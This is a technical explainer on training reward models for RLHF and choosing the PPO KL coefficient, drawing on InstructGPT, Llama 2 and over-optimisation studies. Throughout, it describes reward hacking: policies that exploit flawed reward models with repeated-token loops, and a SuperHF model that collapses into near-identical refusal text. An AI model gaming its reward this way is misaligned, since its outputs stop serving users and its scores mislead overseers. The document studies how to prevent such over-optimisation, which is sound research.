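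The held-out set also has to be large enough to distinguish between checkpoints. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) held out 4,000 of its 400,000 comparisons. When people split 75 to 25 on each pair, a calibrated model's average loss has a standard error of about 0.0075 over 4,000 labels and 0.015 over 1,000. Testing every checkpoint on the same pairs cancels some of this noise.

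During training, engineers save the model at regular intervals and measure its held-out log loss, calibration and accuracy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) did this every 100 steps in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. At that interval, the single training pass in the summarisation project would have produced 14 checkpoints.

Accuracy alone is a weak signal for when to stop training, and log loss is more sensitive to overconfidence. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, trained reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs, but accuracy had not fallen significantly even after five epochs.

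The usual choice is the checkpoint with the lowest log loss on held-out comparisons. The lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low, so the final estimate of the loss should come from a third set of comparisons, not used for training or for choosing the checkpoint. Many recipes lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so the midpoint of a two-epoch run is not equivalent to a finished one-epoch run. Comparing training lengths fairly therefore requires a separate run for each length.

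Held-out comparisons are a poor test of how the reward model scores text that labellers never saw, so the chosen checkpoint needs a further check. An engineer can score several samples from the starting policy for each of a few hundred prompts and measure the spread of scores within each prompt. They can then score repeated text, such as one token written 100 times, and find its lead over the ordinary samples. Dividing that lead by the string's negative log-probability under the starting policy, in nats, gives the KL coefficient below which the string would dominate the optimal policy. For the earlier 16.1-nat loop, a lead of 0.5 gives about 0.03 and a lead of 2 gives 0.12. If the planned coefficient is 0.05, a checkpoint that gives the loop a 2-point lead is unsafe even if its held-out loss is low.

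### The one-epoch habit

InstructGPT did much to establish the practice of training reward models for one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly raised the validation loss.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that a reward model can overfit within a single epoch. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, with each response appearing in eight of them. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, one pass through the data could update the model on the same response eight times, and the model overfitted. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy and log loss.

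In the same project, the supervised fine-tuned model's validation loss began to worsen after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 because its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. A rising validation loss therefore doesn't always mean that a model has become less useful for its next task.

Meta also limited reward-model training, though it had far more data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports training for one epoch on a mixture drawn from 2.9 million comparisons, about half of them Meta's own, because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch of new annotations as a test set.

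Meta's loss also encouraged wider gaps than the standard one. Labellers had marked how strongly they preferred each response, and the loss subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap, with larger margins for clearer preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

With a margin of 1, the loss still has a slope of −0.27 at a reward gap of 2, compared with −0.12 for the standard loss. The margin improved accuracy, especially on clear preferences, but with it the reward gap no longer equals the log odds of a preference.

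More recent recipes vary in the number of epochs. *Regularizing Hidden States* used two epochs when training with LoRA, which learns a small set of added weights while the original ones stay frozen. Validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and didn't improve in a third. The paper used one epoch when training all the weights, which is more prone to overfitting.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, challenged the one-epoch rule. They trained many reward models with different starting models, datasets and settings, then listed the best one for each combination of starting model and data. Eight of these 18 were trained for two epochs. Several of the reward models that worked well in PPO were also trained for more than one epoch.

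That PPO result is weaker evidence about collapse than it may seem. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the policy's best intermediate checkpoint across several settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed could still have scored well.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained its reward model for two epochs instead of the four used by the project it built on, because the model had mostly stopped improving by then and stopping saved compute. It also used label smoothing to reduce overfitting. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained for one epoch of 512 updates. The right number of epochs appears to depend on the data, the learning rate and how many weights are being trained, so each project has to measure it.

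### Rarely compared responses

Zhu and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a simplified problem of choosing among a few fixed options called arms, to explain why a short training run can help. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer arm 1 to either of the others 73% of the time.

The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2 but only one of arms 1 and 3. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the reward gap between arms 1 and 2. The single comparison gives an infinite estimate of the gap between arms 1 and 3, with a 27% chance that the sign is wrong. If it is, a policy trained without an effective KL penalty settles on arm 3, whose true reward is zero.

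Zhu and colleagues prove that more data doesn't remove the problem if some pairs remain rare. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a three-armed case in which the fully trained reward model has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large held-out loss. The 9% is the product of a 36% chance that the rare pair appears exactly once and a 26% chance that its label is wrong.

A single gradient step gives a very different result. Let $n_+(a)$ be the number of comparisons that arm $a$ wins and $n_-(a)$ the number it loses. If all the rewards start equal, then after one step

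$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(a') \;\propto\; \big[n_+(a) - n_-(a)\big] - \big[n_+(a') - n_-(a')\big].$$

The step therefore ranks arms by net wins. Suppose arm 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2 and loses its only comparison with arm 3. Arm 1 then has 461 net wins, arm 3 has 1 and arm 2 has −462. The reward model correctly puts arm 1 first, because a single comparison can't raise arm 3's reward very much.

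But ranking by net wins can also give the wrong order. Arm 3 ranks well above arm 2, although they are equally good. An option that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has 20 net wins, so it outranks one that wins all 10 of its comparisons. And a response with few comparisons keeps a score near its starting value, which isn't necessarily low.

The theorem covers one step of plain gradient descent on a table of separate rewards. A real epoch has hundreds or thousands of steps, and a network computes rewards for different responses from shared features. InstructGPT and most later recipes also use a version of the Adam optimiser, which adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. Weights that few comparisons affect can therefore move further than the theorem suggests.

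### What stopping adds to rescaling

Unlike dividing every score by a constant, early stopping shrinks poorly supported gaps more than well-supported ones.

The table compares two pairs of responses with separate scores, trained by gradient descent in small steps. The first pair has 100 comparisons, split 75 to 25, so the correct gap between its scores is 1.10. The second pair has one comparison. One unit of training is the time the second pair's gap would take to reach 0.5 if it kept growing at its initial rate.

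| Units of training | Gap with 100 comparisons | Gap with one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 4.57 |

After 100 units of training, the reward gap that rests on one label is 4.57, about four times the gap of 1.10 that rests on a hundred labels. Stopping at 0.1 units keeps 87% of the hundred-label gap but shrinks the one-label gap to 0.05. Dividing the rewards by a constant large enough to shrink the one-label gap that much would also reduce the hundred-label gap to 0.01.

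This difference matters for PPO because training pushes the policy toward whichever response scores furthest above the others. It matters less when much of the preference data supports an error. If many labellers preferred answers with code, for example, the reward model learns to favour code markers early in training, and stopping sooner won't remove that preference.

### PPO against the best checkpoint

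Zhu and colleagues also tested whether choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was enough to protect a policy. They relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. The models trained with the standard loss began to overfit after one to two epochs.

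The alternative they proposed, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. Each label starts at 1 for the chosen response. After each epoch, it moves part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,y_t + \eta\,\sigma(\Delta_{t+1}).$$

Here $\Delta_{t+1}$ is the chosen response's lead after the latest training, and $\eta$ was 0.7 in the language-model experiments. If the model still predicts 50% for a pair, the label falls to 0.65 after one epoch and to about 0.55 after two. If the model predicts 95%, the label falls only to 0.965 after one epoch. So labels that the rest of the data doesn't support lose their influence.

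The held-out loss kept falling with smoothing. For both standard training and smoothing, Zhu and colleagues then took the reward-model checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against it. PPO over-optimised the standard reward models within a few thousand steps, while the gold reward kept rising with the smoothed ones.

Selecting the best checkpoint did not prevent over-optimisation, although the test was severe. The KL coefficient was fixed at 0.001, so one point of reward offset 1,000 nats of KL divergence. With that coefficient, a one-in-a-million response takes half of the optimal policy's probability if its reward is only 0.014 higher than that of the other responses. The same checkpoints might have been safe at a more usual coefficient, but Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test.

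In a second experiment, on the Reddit summarisation data, held-out accuracy barely fell with longer training, and the two methods differed little in loss or accuracy. The policies' gold rewards still differed significantly, so a small difference on held-out comparisons can become a large one once PPO optimises the reward.

Iterative data smoothing also needs a stopping point. If it ran forever, every label would drift to 0.5 and every response would receive the same reward. The method works only while the labels of well-supported pairs have moved little and those of poorly supported pairs have moved a lot. Zhu and colleagues restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch. They also designed a version that keeps the correct rewards in the long run, but in preliminary tests it performed worse and overfitted.

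Their explanation concerns random label noise, though they acknowledge that bias may contribute too. Smoothing wouldn't correct a bias that most of the labels share, because the model's predictions would agree with those labels.

### The costs of stopping early

Stopping early can leave the reward model underfitted to real preferences. Azar and colleagues argued that underfitting helps keep the policy near the reference model, but it also gives the policy less information about which responses are better. The invented figures below show how choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss can yield a model that ranks responses slightly worse. Within each checkpoint, the reward gap is the same size for every pair.

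| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Gap | Held-out loss | Held-out loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an epoch | 67% | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| One epoch | 70% | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Two epochs | 71% | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Before rescaling, the one-epoch model has the lowest loss. After rescaling, the two-epoch model is slightly better because it ranks more pairs correctly. This higher accuracy may partly explain why longer training did well on RewardBench 2, which mostly measures accuracy. Engineers could fit a divisor for each checkpoint before comparing them, but rescaling would leave the two-epoch model's poorly supported gaps too wide relative to its other gaps. If such gaps are rare in the held-out data, the average loss hardly reflects them.

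A held-out set can also differ from the text the policy later produces. In InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models carried over to new labellers by training on four groups of labellers and testing on a fifth. Accuracy was slightly lower for the unfamiliar group, at 69.6% compared with 72.4% for familiar ones, but the test did not measure accuracy on new kinds of text.

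*Llama 2* states that reward-model accuracy can fall quickly as the policy's outputs change. The held-out set in the summarisation project was a somewhat harder test because it covered far more pairings of summary-writing systems than the training data did, but none of those systems had trained against the reward model being tested.

Malik and colleagues found a related mismatch in PPO. When the reward model was trained from a different model lineage than the policy, the policy often failed to improve, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't eliminate the problem. They recommend following a successful reward model's recipe to train a new one for one's own policy, instead of using the finished model. Engineers can also stop the policy's training early, which limits how far it moves from the text the reward model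 learned from.

### Label smoothing and soft labels

Label smoothing changes the target instead of the length of training. It assumes that every label has some probability $\alpha$ of being wrong, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss on a single label now has a minimum at a gap of $\Delta = \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight* set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which puts the minimum at 2.94 under this formula. Wider gaps increase the loss, so further training no longer drives the gap towards infinity.

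But smoothing sets the same limit regardless of the amount of evidence. The target gap is 2.94 for both a single comparison and a hundred unanimous ones. For a pair that splits people 75 to 25, smoothing lowers the target from 1.10 to 0.97, which slightly understates a preference that was already well measured.

A gap of 2.94 is still large for PPO. If a response with that lead has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, it would get most of the probability under the optimal policy at any KL coefficient below about 0.21. The limit also applies only to the training pairs, so a response of repeated tokens that no labeller saw can have a larger lead.

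Soft labels can reflect the evidence for each pair. If three out of four labellers choose a response, a label of 0.75 gives the correct target for that vote. Unanimous votes still give a label of 1, but adding one imaginary vote to each side keeps the label below 1. One real vote then gives a label of 2/3 and a target gap of 0.69. Four unanimous votes give a gap of 1.61, and a hundred give 4.62. Collecting more labels is expensive, and iterative data smoothing tries to avoid that expense by using the model's predictions in place of extra votes.

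### A loss with a finite optimum

Hong, Tang and Wang build a similar caution into the loss. Their reward model takes $N$ example comparisons as input along with each response, so users can adapt it to different preferences without retraining it. It gives each response a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$. For a pair of responses, the utilities and confidence scores define a Beta distribution $q$ over $z$, the probability that people prefer the chosen response. The mean of $q$ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, $\sigma(u_c - u_r)$, and higher confidence scores make $q$ narrower.

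The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[\log z] + \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{\lambda}{N}.$$

The first term favours predictions that match the label. The second penalises departures from the uniform distribution, Beta(1,1), under which every value of $z$ is equally likely. This KL divergence is separate from PPO's penalty on the policy. As the predicted preference approaches certainty, the second term grows without limit, which rules out an infinite gap. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that the loss on one comparison has a single minimum, where the mean prediction is

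$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda_N}{2 + 1/\lambda_N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u_c - u_r = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\lambda_N}\right).$$

With $\lambda_N = 1$, the best gap is 0.69, the same as for one real vote plus one imaginary vote on each side. The researchers mostly used $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives a gap of 2.40 with one example comparison and 4.39 with eight. The gap for eight is finite but wider than the limit from label smoothing.

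An ablation supports using the penalty. The researchers reversed a share of the example comparisons and measured how closely the model's choices followed that share. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the penalty and 0.10 with it. The error was 0.26 with a standard Bradley-Terry loss and the same examples. The error measures how well the model adapts to the examples, not whether its confidence matches people's preferences.

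In the reinforcement-learning experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% using a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% using a program that checked answers. The Bradley-Terry reward model was built on a different, larger language model, so the loss may not explain the difference in accuracy. Strengthening the new penalty to $\lambda = 0.5$ lowered accuracy to 50.2%.

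The theorem limits the utility, but the reward in this experiment was the utility multiplied by a positive transformation of the confidence score. At the theoretical optimum for eight examples, a utility gap of 4.39 between two equally confident responses would become a reward gap of about 178. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so this scale did no harm there. In PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, it would overwhelm the KL penalty unless the reward were rescaled first.

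## Choosing the KL coefficient by a sweep

After choosing a reward model checkpoint, engineers still have to choose the KL coefficient β. The best value depends on errors in the reward model that nobody has measured, so no formula gives it. Engineers usually run a sweep, training several policies with different values of β and comparing them.

### Why the learned reward picks the wrong run

The obvious way to compare the runs is by their average score from the reward model, but this favours the policy that exploits the reward model most. Let $\beta_1$ be larger than $\beta_2$, and let the optimal policies at these coefficients have average rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and KL divergences $K_1$ and $K_2$. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own coefficient:

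$$r_1 - \beta_1 K_1 \ge r_2 - \beta_1 K_2, \qquad r_2 - \beta_2 K_2 \ge r_1 - \beta_2 K_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta_1 - \beta_2)(K_2 - K_1) \ge 0$, so $K_2$ is at least as large as $K_1$. The second inequality then gives $r_2 - r_1 \ge \beta_2(K_2 - K_1) \ge 0$. At the optimum, lowering β never lowers the learned reward, so choosing β by that reward means choosing the smallest value in the sweep, however bad the resulting policy's text is. Comparing rewards after subtracting the penalty also favors the smallest β, because lowering β reduces the penalty on any given policy.

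In the earlier example, the reward model scores a rare good response 1 point above ordinary responses and a much rarer degenerate one 3 points above. If their true values are 1 and −3, the two measures can diverge widely.

| β | KL (nats) | Degenerate share | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | under 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.2% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.7% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
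| 0.2 | 8.1 | 57% | 1.97 | −1.45 |
| 0.1 | 13.8 | over 99.99% | 3.00 | −3.00 |

The learned reward is highest at β = 0.1, where almost every response is degenerate. The true reward is highest at 0.3, but the policy collapses at 0.2, and with a slightly different seed or a longer run it might collapse at 0.3 too. So 0.4 may be the better choice, even though the true reward is somewhat lower there.

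### Designing the sweep

Only β should change between runs. Keeping the learning rate fixed is particularly important, because a rate that is too high can ruin a run at any β. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with plain PPO, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

The values of β should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. A first pass might use 0.005, 0.016, 0.05, 0.16 and 0.5, plus a run at 0.

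A curve from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, helps to decide how finely to search after that. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward gained by reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. At half the peak's KL divergence, the policy has 95% of the maximum gain, and at twice the peak's divergence it has 92%. At four times it has 61%, and at about 7.4 times the gain is gone. So a sweep doesn't need to hit the best KL divergence exactly, and falling short is safer than overshooting.

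Small changes in β can produce large changes in KL divergence. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy's divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

Dividing β by about 3.2, as the first pass does at each step, would then multiply the divergence by ten, which is too coarse near the peak. If 0.05 does best in the first pass, a second pass might use 0.035, which would double the divergence, and 0.07, which would halve it. Real runs usually stop before reaching the optimum, so their divergence changes less.

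For each run, engineers should plot gold reward or human preference against the measured KL divergence as well as against β. Two runs with the same β can drift different distances from the reference policy, and the plot shows whether one is better or has only drifted less. Engineers should measure the divergence on held-out prompts, with responses sampled from the policy's full distribution.

The gold measure must not share the reward model's mistakes. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and tested them with the other. The two models tended to score the same response similarly, so the second probably missed many of the first one's errors. Human raters, or a judge built from different data, are a better check.

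Telling neighbouring values of β apart takes many human comparisons. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points with 64 independent judgements, and 2.5 points with 400.

Someone should also read samples from every run, starting with those the reward model scored highest. In the example above, 1.7% of responses at β = 0.3 are degenerate, so a reader has a 29% chance of seeing at least one in 20 random samples and a 97% chance in 200.

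Each value of β needs several seeds, preferably three or more, so a sweep can take a long time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) reports that one PPO run with a 13-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size took three days on a 256-core TPU pod. Six values of β with three seeds each would take 54 days on that hardware.

A sweep on a smaller policy may give a usable first estimate of the coefficient. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They tried only two policy sizes, so the estimate still needs checking on the larger policy.

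### What published sweeps found

In the sweep for InstructGPT (2022), labellers rated the overall quality of the policies' responses. Ratings were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for their final models. At β = 2, a one-point gain in reward offsets only half a nat of KL divergence, so the policy can barely move away from its starting point. β needed tuning even though these runs also trained on pretraining data.

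A second InstructGPT sweep tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace that extra training. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and penalized divergence from the original GPT-3 model instead of the fine-tuned one. PPO had made the policy worse at two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD. Raising β as far as 2.0 didn't fully restore its performance, and it sharply reduced the learned reward. A large β can therefore remove most of the benefit of PPO without preserving every skill the model started with.

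Mukobi and colleagues (2023) tested ten values of the KL coefficient β in PPO. The average reward was −2.86 at β = 0 and only slightly higher, −2.77, at 0.1. It rose to −1.85 at 0.2, then fell to −2.07 at 0.25 and −2.13 at 0.4.

The lowest β would have produced the highest learned reward at the exact optimum, but here it produced the lowest because PPO failed to optimise the reward at all. Mukobi and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Across a wider set of about a hundred runs with various settings, 37% of their PPO runs diverged, and only 15% increased the reward. So poor results at β = 0 aren't always due to reward hacking. Hacked and failed runs both produce bad text, but only hacked runs have a high learned reward.

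The peak at β = 0.2 is also less certain than it appears. Mukobi and colleagues kept the other settings from their best PPO run, which used β = 0.2, and this may have favoured 0.2 in the sweep. Each average came from 400 responses. If the scores varied as much as those of the paper's PPO model on test prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.09 from sampling alone. The average at 0.2 is 0.22 higher than at 0.25, which is then less than two standard errors of the difference, even without counting variation between seeds.

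Reward hacking did appear in the paper's own method, SuperHF, which doesn't use PPO. SuperHF samples 16 responses to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one, and fine-tunes the model on it with a KL penalty. Without the penalty (β = 0), the method reached its highest rewards, but responses to different prompts became very similar. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model responded that the conversation violated community standards, then repeated several sentences almost word for word. It gave much the same answer to nearly every hostile test question.

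With a coefficient of 0.35, SuperHF's reward was slightly lower, and its responses were about as varied as those of the starting model. Mukobi and colleagues also swept the coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 with five seeds, starting from either a base model or an instruction-tuned one. When they started from the instruction-tuned model, a wider range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied responses. These values don't transfer to PPO, because SuperHF's penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy.

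Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. In pilot runs, they tried KL coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, and scored each policy by its average over 11 benchmarks. With the smaller reward model, performance dropped considerably as β shrank. The larger one worked with lower values, and its best policy scored higher than the smaller one's. They chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger.

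The best β also depended on the benchmark. The lowest β gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so a policy that followed these models more closely scored higher with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the lowest β also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems. Using AlpacaEval 2 alone as the gold measure would therefore have meant choosing a β that damaged other abilities.

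In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) varied β to study how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.48 at β = 0, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. However, the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy as β rose.

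These correlations don't identify the best β for a policy. It matters more that β = 0.5 could make training collapse. Wen and colleagues suggest that beyond some point the KL term dominates the later stages of training and makes PPO's results less predictable. They don't describe the output of the collapsed runs, so those runs may not have collapsed into repeated tokens. Even so, raising β after every collapse could cause another one.

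Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with an algorithm designed around the KL penalty. PPO trains a policy and a value model with separate losses. KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ) instead estimates the value of choosing each token, and defines that value as

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s),$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $V(s)$ the value of the text before that token. Training the estimate therefore changes the policy as well.

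Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. They varied β and plotted the final learned reward against KL divergence on held-out prompts. The two algorithms had similar curves. The reward didn't rise steadily with the divergence. They attribute this to noise in training, and they had too little computing power for many repeat runs. Someone who runs a sweep with one run per value could easily mistake such noise for a best β.

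GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every β tested. The uncertainty was large because it compared responses to only 32 prompts for each combination of β and dataset, judging each pair once in each order. Still, the result suggests that two policies with similar learned reward and KL divergence can differ in quality. Brown and colleagues had no gold reward, so their curves can't show where over-optimisation began.

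### Why β doesn't carry over

A β that works with one reward model can fail with another that ranks responses identically but scores them on a different scale, because multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by that constant. To choose where to start the sweep, one can sample several responses per prompt from the starting policy, measure the spread of scores within each prompt, and scale β in proportion. If the old reward model had a spread of 1 and worked well with β = 0.02, the sweep for a new one with a spread of 3 could start around 0.06.

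In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model always labelled the better of two responses as the winner, however small the difference, which left the proxy reward models miscalibrated. The researchers corrected the reward scale only after training the policies. That was reasonable for their main runs, where β was 0, but in the runs with a KL penalty, the uncorrected scale determined how strongly each β restrained the policy.

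Reward models with the same scale can still need different values of β, because they make different mistakes. Suppose two models have the same spread on ordinary responses, but one scores a loop of repeated tokens 0.5 points above them and the other scores it 2 points above. The second model needs a β four times as large to keep the loop equally rare. Differences like this may explain the results with the 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models. Ivison and colleagues explain those results by citing earlier evidence that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

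Response length matters too, since the KL penalty adds up over tokens. A drift of 0.05 nats per token comes to 2.7 nats over a 53-token summary but 51 nats over a 1,024-token answer. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.13 points for the summary and 2.6 points for the answer.

Ivison and colleagues found PPO quite robust without normalising rewards, even though their reward models had very different output ranges. This is some evidence that reward scale isn't a major concern. But their runs made only one pass through the prompts, so training may have ended before differences in scale had their full effect, and the result may not hold for longer runs.

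### Adjusting β during training

Instead of fixing β, one can choose a KL divergence and let the code adjust β to reach it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, because runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. After each batch, their controller calculates

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

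Suppose the target is 6 nats and β is 0.05. If the measured divergence is 6.6, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%, to 0.0505. If the divergence is 9, the error would be 0.5, but clipping limits it to 0.2, so β rises by only 2%.

A KL target compensates for the reward scale because the final policy maximises reward at a given divergence, and tripling every reward doesn't change which policy does that. The controller settles at a β three times as large. With a fixed β, tripling normally distributed rewards multiplies the optimal policy's divergence by nine, for example from 6 nats to 54.

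The KL target still has to be chosen, so the sweep now runs over targets, such as 3, 6, 12 and 24 nats, with the same gold measurements as before. Using a KL target makes comparisons between reward models fairer, because policies trained to the same target end at roughly the same distance from the reference model.

A KL target can't correct a reward model that ranks nonsense too high. A policy that produces the earlier 16.1-nat loop in about 41% of its responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, would meet a KL target of 6 nats.

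The controller is also slow. β can rise by at most 55% over the 22 batches in which the favoured response in the earlier example grew from 1% of the batch to half of it. β can also fall too low early in training, because the policy starts at zero divergence and β falls by 2% per batch until the divergence nears the target. If that takes 100 batches, β drops to 13% of its starting value and takes about another 100 batches to recover. A lower limit on β would reduce this risk.

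Ivison and colleagues used a fixed KL coefficient and noted that most recent PPO implementations had moved away from adaptive control. Mukobi and colleagues also kept β fixed, at 0.2, though they took most of their settings from the StackLLaMA project, where β fell from 0.2 to 0.1 during training.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues' results are a serious objection to spending so much effort on β. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalties. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty, though a larger penalty made it level off earlier in training. They conclude that the penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would.

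At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the penalty steers the policy towards whatever raises the proxy reward most per nat of divergence, and exploits such as repetition can raise it with very little divergence.

If the finding holds generally, a single run at β = 0 could replace much of the sweep. Engineers would save checkpoints, measure each one's KL divergence and gold reward, and keep the best. The run takes little compute, so it is a reasonable first experiment even if the finding does not hold generally. Later runs with a penalty can be compared with its curve of gold reward against KL divergence. The penalty is improving the policy if those runs lie above the curve, and only limiting distance if they fall on it.

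The finding is less surprising because typical penalties are weak. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 would have a KL divergence of 1,250 nats from the reference policy. The normal approximation surely breaks down long before that, but real runs generally stop at a small fraction of this divergence, so the number of training steps may limit the policy's drift as much as β does.

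One can check whether a run has reached its optimum by measuring how fast $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ rises with reward among responses to the same prompt. The formula for the optimal policy gives a slope of $1/\beta$, which is 20 nats per point of reward at β = 0.05. If the measured slope is only 2, the policy is still far from its optimum, and further training could take it much further from the reference model.

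This could also reconcile the finding with InstructGPT's poor human ratings at β = 0. Gao and colleagues tracked the gold reward throughout training, including its peak, while the InstructGPT runs had a fixed length of 256,000 episodes. An unpenalised policy could have passed its peak well before the end.

Stopping early is also risky because someone has to notice the peak in time. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. By their fitted curve, a policy that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700. A sudden collapse could happen between two checkpoints. A penalty strong enough to hold the policy in place removes the need for careful timing, but many fixed coefficients are too weak for that. Ivison and colleagues used a penalty, but when they trained for more than one pass through the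 prompts, performance didn't improve and some runs collapsed entirely.

Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also studied a gradual loss of quality, not a collapse into repeated tokens. Their result is good evidence that the KL penalty doesn't make a flawed reward model more reliable, but weaker evidence that a run without the penalty is equally safe.

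Sometimes no β gives a good policy. *The (N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) tests language models on a game in which they combine N given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target K. With a learned reward, none of the coefficients tried worked well, probably because a wrong equation can look almost exactly like a right one, and the reference model may assign both about the same probability. The KL penalty then does not push the policy toward the right equation, so any improvement has to come from the reward, for instance from an ensemble of reward models combined with a small penalty.

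### Zero penalty with automatic checkers

Many recent reasoning models were trained with β = 0, but mostly with a reward from a program that checks the answer. Such a reward behaves differently from a learned reward model when the penalty becomes very small, so these runs don't show that the penalty is obsolete.

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As the KL coefficient β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on correct answers and keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. If the reference model writes fluent solutions, so does this policy. With a learned reward, the same limit puts all the probability on whichever response has the highest score, even if it is one token repeated a hundred times. At exactly β = 0, the objective with a checker no longer favours fluent solutions over odd ones, but a response still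 has to contain the right answer to receive a reward.

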